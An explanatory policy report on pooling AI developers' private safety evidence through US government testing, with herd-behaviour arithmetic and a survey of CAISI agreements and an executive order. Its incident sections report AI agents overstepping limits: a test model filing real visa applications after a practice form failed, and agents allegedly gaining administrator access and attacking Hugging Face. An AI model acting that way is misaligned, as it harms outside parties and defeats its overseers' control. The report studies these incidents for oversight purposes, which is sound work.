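# Pooling AI developers' private pre-deployment safety evidence through government testing

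## What private safety evidence do AI developers hold, and what would pooling it mean?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether its safeguards reliably make it refuse dangerous requests. The results are pre-deployment evidence. Each developer can see all of its own evidence but only the parts of its rivals' evidence that they choose to publish. Pooling would mean combining the developers' evidence so that a decision to release any one model could draw on all of it.

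Suppose a developer finds, two weeks before a launch, that its new model with the safeguards switched off can guide untrained volunteers through a toxin-making step that earlier models got wrong. A rival released a model of about the same ability last week, with a safety report that mentions chemical and biological testing but gives no detail. The rival may have seen the same result and released anyway because it judged its safeguards sufficient, in which case it may have a safeguard worth copying. It may have run an easier test and missed the problem, in which case its release is no evidence of safety. Or it may have tested properly and found nothing because its model lacks the ability, in which case the problem is specific to the developer's own model. The developer can't tell from the release which of these happened, and could easily conclude that the danger must be tolerable. If a series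 of developers each drew that conclusion from their rivals' releases, whatever their own tests showed, they would form a release cascade.

Outsiders were in roughly this position when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI announced the model with scores on a subset of capability benchmarks. The post compares these with the scores of two competing models. On one web-browsing test, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 89.3%, against 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. From these comparisons, the post guesses that GPT-5.4 Pro would also lead on a test of virology skills, which is much weaker evidence than a result from that test.

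### What the developers know and others don't

A private signal is evidence about risk that one developer holds and others do not. The most formal signals come from dangerous-capability tests, which measure how far a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar threats. Many of these tests use a non-public version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a model trained to refuse will look harmless on a weapons test whether or not it has the knowledge. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. A rival can't repeat such a test by buying a subscription, because the public version will refuse.

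Other evidence turns up without anyone testing for it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The State Department could have noticed these applications, but much internal misbehaviour involves no outside party who could detect it. For example, California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that some of the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

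US agencies now have terms for such events. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the institute wrote with two security agencies, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses matter for pooling because they should be more common than incidents and a developer can easily keep them to itself.

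Developers also hold evidence of safeguard failures, such as when a tester finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals or a monitoring system misses what an agent is doing. After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This knowledge is useful to any other company running agents, but before July only people inside OpenAI could have had it.

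Developers hold some evidence that nobody writes up, such as an abandoned test, an intermediate version of the model that behaved oddly and went back for more training, or an engineer's unease. It is hard to tell how much of this evidence exists. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access that, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, covers model checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work. Apollo Research, one of the four, will also see flagged behaviours and records of interventions. The inclusion of conversations suggests that the documents leave some things out. California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, which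 KPBS reports is more than the company had made public. The figure is one side's account in a lawsuit and doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious, but it suggests that the public record held only part of what the company knew.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish some of their evidence in system cards, the safety reports that come out with a model. A good card gives results from dangerous-capability tests, comparisons with other models and sometimes the findings of outside testers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judges that Anthropic's card covers model comparisons and contamination (a model having seen the test answers during training) more fully than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. The card also includes results from the British government's testers. But some of its headline results depend on Anthropic's internal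 test frameworks, on large computing budgets or on configurations that outsiders cannot get, and Simula found this common across the industry. A rival cannot tell from such a result how its own model would score on the same test.

Other cards disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help attackers with biological and similar weapons, but not the tests' methods or scope. Disclosure is even more limited across the wider market. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of 30 AI agents and no third-party testing data for 23. The study covers browser and workflow tools as well as chatbots, so it is only a rough guide to the frontier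 companies.

The developer in the toxin example would most want to know how close the rival came to its own limit and why it judged the result acceptable. On these points, the cards depend on the companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which results should delay a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without a written threshold, outsiders cannot tell a comfortable pass from a result that the company decided to accept. Cards also tend to describe the finished model, so they usually omit earlier versions that failed and models that were never released.

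### Common risk and model-specific risk

How much one developer's evidence should matter to another depends on whether the danger is a common risk, shared by all models of a given capability or training method, or a model-specific risk, unique to one model.

A chemistry test called DualChem gives an example of a risk common to many models. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, built it in partnership with the US government's testing centre and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The test has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use and then, in most cases, answered it anyway. A developer that saw this only in its own model might blame a mistake in its own training. The same result across some 30 models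 suggests that the cause lies in how companies currently train models to refuse, or possibly in a quirk of the test.

A model-specific risk would arise, for example, if one company's last round of training accidentally removed its model's refusals in a single language. The company would need to find that out, but no amount of evidence from its competitors would reveal the problem.

Real incidents often combine a fault at one company with a risk that others share. The practice form failed to load because of a fault in Anthropic's test set-up, but other companies' agents may well share the model's readiness to go and find the real form. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson called the problem "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. A defendant has an interest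 in saying this, but if the claim is right, each company held evidence about a common risk that it could easily have mistaken for a local accident.

A little arithmetic shows why pooling bears mainly on common risk. Write the danger of developer *i*'s model as *c + mᵢ*, where *c* is the common part and *mᵢ* the part peculiar to that model. A test returns *xᵢ = c + mᵢ + eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is measurement error. Suppose six developers run the same test, their errors are independent with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared miss), and nobody knows anything about *c* beforehand. A developer with only its own result then estimates the danger of its own model with a variance of 1. What the other five results add depends on how much the models differ:

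| Variance of the model-specific part | Own result only | Six results pooled | Limit with endless contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all danger is common) | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 9 (models differ greatly) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |

If all the danger is common to all six models, the six results measure the same thing, and averaging them removes most of the error. Pooling reduces a developer's uncertainty very little when the models differ greatly. It still helps a little with model-specific risk, because a developer who learns that the other five saw nothing has reason to look for a fault specific to its own model.

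The assumption that errors are independent is strong. If all six developers rely on the same flawed test, the average will be flawed too, and the pooled result will look more certain than it should. The results also have to be comparable, which is doubtful given the state of the system cards.

### Three routes: who collects, who combines, who hears back

An aggregator is the body that receives evidence from more than one developer, combines it into a judgement that no contributor could have reached alone, and decides what to return. It must return something to the people who decide on releases, early enough for them to use it. A government office that collects every developer's test results but returns nothing has not pooled the evidence. The aggregator needn't return the raw results, since a warning, a harder test, or word that four of six developers saw the same thing could each change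 a decision.

One way to pool evidence is for a single government body to test every developer's models. In the United States this is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026), which makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Because a government tester runs the tests itself, it doesn't have to take developers' word and can put every model through the same test, which makes it the natural place to combine results.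 It is less clear what developers learn in return. The NIST announcement of CAISI's agreements mentions driving voluntary product improvements, so a developer presumably hears about its own model. Evaluators from across government give feedback through a taskforce of interagency experts. The announcement describes no way for a developer to learn what the tests found in other developers' models.

Developers can also file reports with an authority, which contain only what the developer noticed and chose, or had, to write down. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up in October 2026, is designing a federal reporting process. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report after their systems break out, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). California already takes incident reports, and Random Lengths News' *California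 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals to expand them. An authority that received reports from every developer could spot patterns across them, but incident reporting generally goes one way, from company to authority, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also warns that many near-misses will fall below the threshold for a report. It is an industry body with an obvious preference for voluntary channels, but its point about thresholds seems right. In principle, the authority could also send information back to companies. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, wants a process that lets companies as well as agencies identify potential harms, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

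The remaining route is for developers to share evidence with each other. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety and security information under a voluntary agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also considers direct arrangements between two companies, such as testing each other's models or telling each other about near-misses. Every company that contributes evidence also receives some in return. This route is weaker at combining the evidence. Each member can combine what it receives, but it is hard to know from outside whether anyone at the FMF combines the contributions into one estimate, and Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The FMF says that it brings together the teams who build technical solutions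 to the risks, but those people may not take part in their companies' release decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Deep access to one company's evidence can also leave its rivals no better informed. In September 2026 six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent outside assessment of their safety practices. The assessors' reports on each company go to a committee of that company's board, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. An assessor who worked inside two of those companies would know more about the risks they share than either company does, but that knowledge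 would not inform either company's next release decision unless the assessor's contracts allowed it to carry findings from one to the other.

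## How much would pooling add to what rivals' releases already reveal?

A rival's release is some evidence that its model is safe, since a company that had found a serious danger would probably have held the model back. If developers could infer most of their rivals' private evidence from releases, pooling would add little. But economists showed in 1992 why this kind of inference often fails.

### Learning from what others do

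Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts by thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what that tip was. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

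Everyone in the queue chooses sensibly given what they know, but when the second person follows the first, she hides her own tip from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the herd externality. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as the point where a person's action no longer depends on their private signal. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a long enough queue will almost certainly reach that point, and shows that the crowd often settles on the wrong action.

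A developer may release a model if it estimates that the probability of the model being dangerous is below some threshold. Rivals then learn only that the estimate was below the threshold. If one company puts the probability at 5% and another puts it at 45%, and both release, rivals can't tell the two estimates apart. The second company may also have based its estimate partly on what the first did, in which case its release provides less new evidence than it seems to.

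Pooling would give developers the signals themselves. There is an exact rule for combining signals whose errors are independent. It uses the odds of danger, meaning the probability that the technology is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that signal if the technology is dangerous divided by the chance of getting it if the technology is safe. The rule multiplies the starting odds by every likelihood ratio, or, in logarithms, adds them up:

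posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The order of the signals makes no difference to this sum. In a cascade, the order can decide the outcome.

### Five developers and one technology

The simplest model in Bikhchandani and colleagues' paper applies directly here. Suppose five developers decide in turn whether to release models that share a technology. Before any testing, the technology is equally likely to be safe for all of them or dangerous for all of them. Each developer runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each developer also sees the earlier decisions, but not the test results behind them. Releasing a dangerous technology is as bad as holding back a safe one, so a developer releases if it thinks the probability of danger is below 50%, holds back if it is above 50%, and tosses a coin if it is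 exactly 50%.

A "danger" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a "safe" result has a ratio of 3/7. Suppose the five results, in order, are safe, safe, danger, danger, danger.

1. The first developer's odds of danger are 3/7, which is a probability of 30%. It releases.
2. The second developer infers that the first one saw "safe" and adds its own "safe" result. Its odds are (3/7)², or about 16%. It releases.
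3. The third developer sees "danger". It knows that the first developer saw "safe", but it can't be sure about the second, which might have seen "danger", ended up at exactly 50% and released on a coin toss. The second developer would release with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65 if the technology were dangerous, and 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85 if it were safe. The third developer's odds are therefore 3/7 × 0.65/0.85 × 7/3, or 0.76, which puts the danger at about 43%. It releases despite its own test.
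4. The fourth developer realises that the third would have released whatever its test found, so the third release adds nothing. It also sees "danger", reaches the same 43% and releases. The fifth does the same.

Pooling the five results gives odds of (3/7)² × (7/3)³ = 7/3, so the probability of danger is 70% and all five developers should hold. But all five have released, including three whose own tests indicated danger. Their five releases contain less evidence than two test results would, though an outsider who saw five careful companies release in a row might find them very reassuring.

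### Isolation, watching and pooling

That sequence of results was unlucky, so it doesn't show how often watching rivals goes wrong. One measure of this is the chance that at least one developer releases when the technology is dangerous.

Five developers acting alone each have a 30% chance of a false "safe" result. The chance that all five hold back their releases is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one releases is 83%.

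If the developers watch one another in sequence, they avoid a release only when the first two both hold. The first holds with probability 0.7. The second then holds if it sees "danger" (0.7), or if it sees "safe" and the coin flip favors holding (0.3 × ½), which adds up to 0.85. The probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The other three then hold whatever their tests find, because the reasoning that produced the run of releases also works in reverse. The chance of at least one release is therefore 40.5%.

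If all five follow the majority of the pooled results, they release only when at least three tests wrongly come back "safe". The probability of this is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or 16%.

| When the technology is dangerous | Each acts alone | Each watches earlier decisions | All follow the pooled majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer releases | 83% | 40.5% | 16% |
| All five release | 0.2% | 19.5% | 16% |
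| Average number of releases | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

If a single release is enough to do the damage, watching rivals is much safer than deciding in isolation, because an early decision to hold a model back restrains a later developer whose own test happened to miss the danger. This requires rivals to notice that a company has held a model back, which is harder to see than a launch. Pooling then removes more than half of the risk that remains after developers watch one another.

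If harm instead grows with the number of dangerous releases, nearly all of the improvement comes from pooling. Watching one another barely lowers the average number of dangerous releases, because the first two developers are as likely to go wrong as they would be alone and the later three are only a little less likely to. Its main effect is that all five developers tend to be right or wrong together.

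The 83% figure is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, any of *N* agents can take an action that affects everyone. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The agents all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are unbiased. But the most optimistic agent decides, and the most optimistic estimate tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, even as the average estimate gets closer to it.

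The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is sharing data and reasoning. They warn that this can be slow and costly, that the data may be hazardous to share, and that people who have seen the same facts may still disagree. Without communicating, an agent can also ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. In the example, a developer that saw "safe" and learned that the other four had all seen "danger" would put the probability of danger at 93%. If all five applied this reasoning to a test with only two outcomes, none would release. With finer-grained estimates, each agent can instead demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. For four agents in one version of the model, the best policy is to act only when the estimated benefit exceeds the typical error.

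*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial and notes that they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection has some force here, because restraint can keep a safe technology from being released. By symmetry, the row for all five releasing also gives the chance that all five withhold a safe technology, which is 0.2% in isolation, 19.5% with watching and 16% with pooling. A society that cared only about getting safe technology quickly would therefore prefer isolated developers. Compared with watching, though, pooling reduces both the chance of releasing a dangerous technology and the chance of withholding a safe one.

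### Unequal losses and different thresholds

The example treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, and changing this can reverse the effect of pooling. Suppose that releasing a dangerous technology is three times as bad as holding back a safe one. A developer should then release only if it thinks the chance of danger is below 25%. A single "safe" result lowers that chance only to 30%, so the first developer holds back whatever its test finds. Its decision therefore reveals nothing about its test, so the second developer is in the same position, and no one ever releases. Pooling would allow some releases, because four "safe" results out of five lower the chance of danger to about 7%. The developers would then release a safe technology 53% of the time and a dangerous one 3% of the time.

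Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. A company that holds back loses customers to its rivals, while a release that goes wrong hurts many people outside the company. Suppose each developer therefore treats holding back a safe model as three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. It will release unless it thinks the probability of danger is above 75%. One "danger" result puts that probability at only 70%, so all five developers release whatever they find, and their releases are no evidence of safety. If they pooled their results, they would all hold back whenever at least four of the five tests found danger, which happens 53% of the time when the technology is dangerous. This case looks closer to the frontier AI market than the cautious case does, and in it releases reveal the least and pooling can add the most. Even with pooling, the developers would still release a dangerous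 technology 47% of the time, because better evidence doesn't change how they weigh the losses.

A developer may also not know its rivals' thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, which suggests that this is common. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a particular rival releases regardless of its tests. That rival's release lowers the developer's estimate of the danger from 50% to 43%, compared with 30% if the rival were known to follow its tests. If the developer's own test result is "danger", its estimate rises to 64% and it holds. Doubts about rivals therefore make cascades less likely, as long as developers account for those doubts. The doubts also make releases less informative, which strengthens the case for sharing the evidence directly.

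### System cards and the timing of evidence

System cards give rivals more information than a yes or no would, which in theory matters a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by the economist In Ho Lee (1993) that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because finely graded choices reveal the beliefs behind them.

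Suppose each developer in the example published its honest estimate of the danger when it released. The third developer would see estimates of 30% and 16% and know that both earlier tests had come back "safe". After its own "danger" result it would still release, but it would publish an estimate of 30%, instead of the 7% it would have published after another "safe" result. The fourth developer could therefore infer the third's bad result, and its own estimate would be exactly 50%. The fifth would reach 70% and hold back its model. Good system cards could therefore end a cascade, although in this case at least three developers would already have released. Real cards are far from giving a single comparable estimate of danger, and a developer has reasons to make its own model look safe.

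A little extra information may be enough to end a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can do so, because the whole crowd is relying on only a few early signals. Suppose an outside laboratory published a "danger" finding after the first two releases, using a test that is right only 65% of the time. The third developer would put the probability of danger at 59% if its own test found danger and 21% if it didn't. Its decision would again depend on its own test, so later developers could learn from that decision. The paper also shows that a noisy public announcement before the first decision can leave some later people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative.

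The 16% figure for pooling assumes that all five developers finish testing before any of them releases. If each developer instead shares its result only when it decides whether to release, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous technology is 48%, slightly worse than the 40.5% from watching alone. Two early holds no longer guarantee that later developers will hold, because a few false "safe" results can bring a later developer's estimate of the danger back to even or below. Sharing in sequence still cuts the average number of dangerous releases from 1.4 to 1.2 and the chance that all five release from 19.5% to 6.5%. But it does little for the first developer to reach a new capability, which has no rivals' results on that capability to use. Much of the benefit of pooling therefore depends on several developers having relevant evidence before the first release, which is most plausible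 when their models are close in ability.

### When the models differ

So far all the danger in the example has been common risk. Now suppose some of it is model-specific, so that any given rival's model has an 80% chance of matching the developer's own (both safe or both dangerous). A test that is 70% accurate for the rival's model is then right about the developer's model only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

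With the same five results as before, the pool no longer gives everyone the same answer. The first developer has its own "safe" result, plus one "safe" and three "danger" results from rivals, so it puts the chance that its own model is dangerous at 53%. The third developer has its own "danger" result, and its rivals' results cancel out, so it stays at 70%. Both should still hold back their models, though for the first developer it is a close call. If the chance of a match were 70%, the first developer would reach 45% and would be right to release. An aggregator that announced a single verdict for the whole industry would override a real difference between the two models.

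### Five results may be worth fewer than two

The assumption that errors are independent probably does the most to flatter pooling, since developers with similar tests will tend to miss the same dangers. Statisticians discount for this by calculating an effective number of signals:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of signals and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Five signals with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case, however many more developers join.

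The formula describes how precise an average is. It doesn't directly give the chance that a majority is wrong, which depends on how the tests come to be correlated. If all five tests share a single outcome, right or wrong, half the time and are independent the other half, their correlation is 0.5. When the technology is dangerous, the chance of at least one release then becomes 57% in isolation, 35% with watching and 23% with pooling. Pooling still gives the lowest chance, but its advantage over watching falls from 24 percentage points to 12.

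Correlation also makes agreement among the tests much weaker evidence. Five "danger" results would put the probability of danger at 99% if the tests were independent, but with this much correlation they put it at 74%, hardly more than the 70% that one developer gets from its own test. An aggregator that treated the results as independent would be badly overconfident, whether all five were "danger" or all five were "safe". The correlation could be higher still if a single body tested every model with the same flawed method.

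The correlation between developers' safety tests is hard to measure because developers keep the results private. The closest evidence comes from language models acting as judges of text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify the logical relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

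More capable models don't seem to solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judged which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general benchmark. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

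These studies cover models grading text, whereas a developer's dangerous-capability test also involves human experts, laboratory work and decisions about how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, so the correlation could well be lower. But developers increasingly use language models to supervise other models, so some of the same errors probably get into their safety results. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, though the smaller models were much less accurate. If safety tests behave similarly, a pool would gain more from a different kind of test than from another company running the same kind.

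### Do AI developers actually follow one another?

No one appears to have directly measured release cascades among AI developers. Recent formal work on AI competition mostly studies why companies race even when they understand the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a risky technology while each watches whether the other has stopped. Both already know how the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances, so a firm that sees its rival carry on learns only that stopping alone would leave it behind, and nothing new about the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, and finds that this makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. That is a good argument for transparency about capabilities, but it would hold even if no developer had private evidence about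 risk.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning about danger, both from developing a technology and from waiting. It focuses on how a regulator should limit a firm's pace during that learning, rather than on what one developer can infer from another.

Competition can produce a series of releases without a cascade. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because a catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, the risk doesn't affect how players compare winning with losing, and each deploys as if it didn't exist. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise attributes fast development to the contest for commercial leadership combined with the shared risk. In an illustrative version of the model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

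Some behavioural evidence supports the competitive explanation. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, which was faster and paid more, even in the version where the private risk could reach 90%. Being behind made them take more risks. A player who switches to the unsafe option after an opponent pulls ahead may look like someone in a cascade, but is responding to the score rather than learning about the danger.

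Developers may also learn from what happens after a release. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that each generation of systems deployed without catastrophe widens what people implicitly accept as safe for the next. If that is right, developers are probably giving too much weight to periods without visible harm. Suppose a dangerous technology had a 10% chance of causing visible harm before the next developer's decision. If no harm appeared, a developer who had put the chance of danger at 50% should lower it only to 47%, a much smaller change than a single test result would produce.

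These explanations make different predictions. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity from a cascade is brittle because it rests on very little information, while conformity from penalties or direct payoffs tends to get stronger as more people join. If a modest public finding of danger led several developers to delay their models, that would suggest they had been relying on one another's releases. If they carried on as before, competition would be the likelier cause. A more direct test would compare what each developer's own evidence showed on the day of its decision with what it then did, but a researcher would need the companies' internal results.

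## What does US government testing collect, and who sees the results?

US government testers already have the kind of access that pooling requires. By May 2026, five of the leading American developers had agreed to let them examine models before release. It is much harder to find out what the developers get back, partly because the government has since made the programme less visible.

### The testing agreements

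CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

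The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its core work of testing frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't explain what changed or mention an agreement with Meta.

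NIST reported that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that their developers had not released. NIST did not break the figure down, so it could cover many models or repeated tests of a few. The unreleased models are especially relevant to pooling because rivals may not know they exist. Only the developer and its testers would know what such a model could do, and whether a safety finding was the reason for holding it back.

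Developers often reduce or remove safeguards before CAISI tests their models, so it can compare what different companies' models can do regardless of how readily each one refuses. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which presumably lets testers use secret material but could also prevent them from telling most of a developer's staff what they found.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through TRAINS, an interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes. If anyone in the US government compares different companies' unreleased models, the taskforce is a likely place to do it. NIST lists information-sharing among the purposes of the agreements, but the announcement doesn't specify who shares with whom, or whether developers hear the taskforce's feedback.

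### What the executive order added

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 created a second testing process, under the Treasury and two security agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the military, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order gave the agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

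1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on it, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
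4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property, use and nondisclosure terms apply.
5. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

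The order is unclear about how far the NSA director's power extends. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* interprets it as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which would leave a lot depending on one assessor.

Section 3 also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for AI models, so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers may not feel free to refuse, however, since the Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

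The order's most important phrase for pooling is "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't limit developers to assessments of their own models, so an agency could read it as permission to tell one company what it found in another's model. The agency could also tell each company only its own score, or decide that sharing was never appropriate. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that participating companies will learn how their own models score, but adds that developers without security clearance may not. The nondisclosure terms could restrict sharing further if they cover the conclusions testers draw from a company's secrets as well as the secrets themselves.

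The order is much more definite about sharing in Section 2, which directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. It would collect evidence from many contributors, combine it and return something they can use. But it covers software flaws generally, and a developer could receive every patch without learning anything about how dangerous its rivals' models are.

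The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a toxin but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered frontier model. Evidence about that danger would have to come through CAISI's own agreements, which cover biological and chemical risks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration didn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

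OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had some influence over the White House's classified cybersecurity review for frontier AI models. They reviewed a draft and sent joint feedback, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites reporting by Politico. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. The joint feedback shows that these close competitors have some capacity to work together on government testing, though it falls well short of sharing what the tests found.

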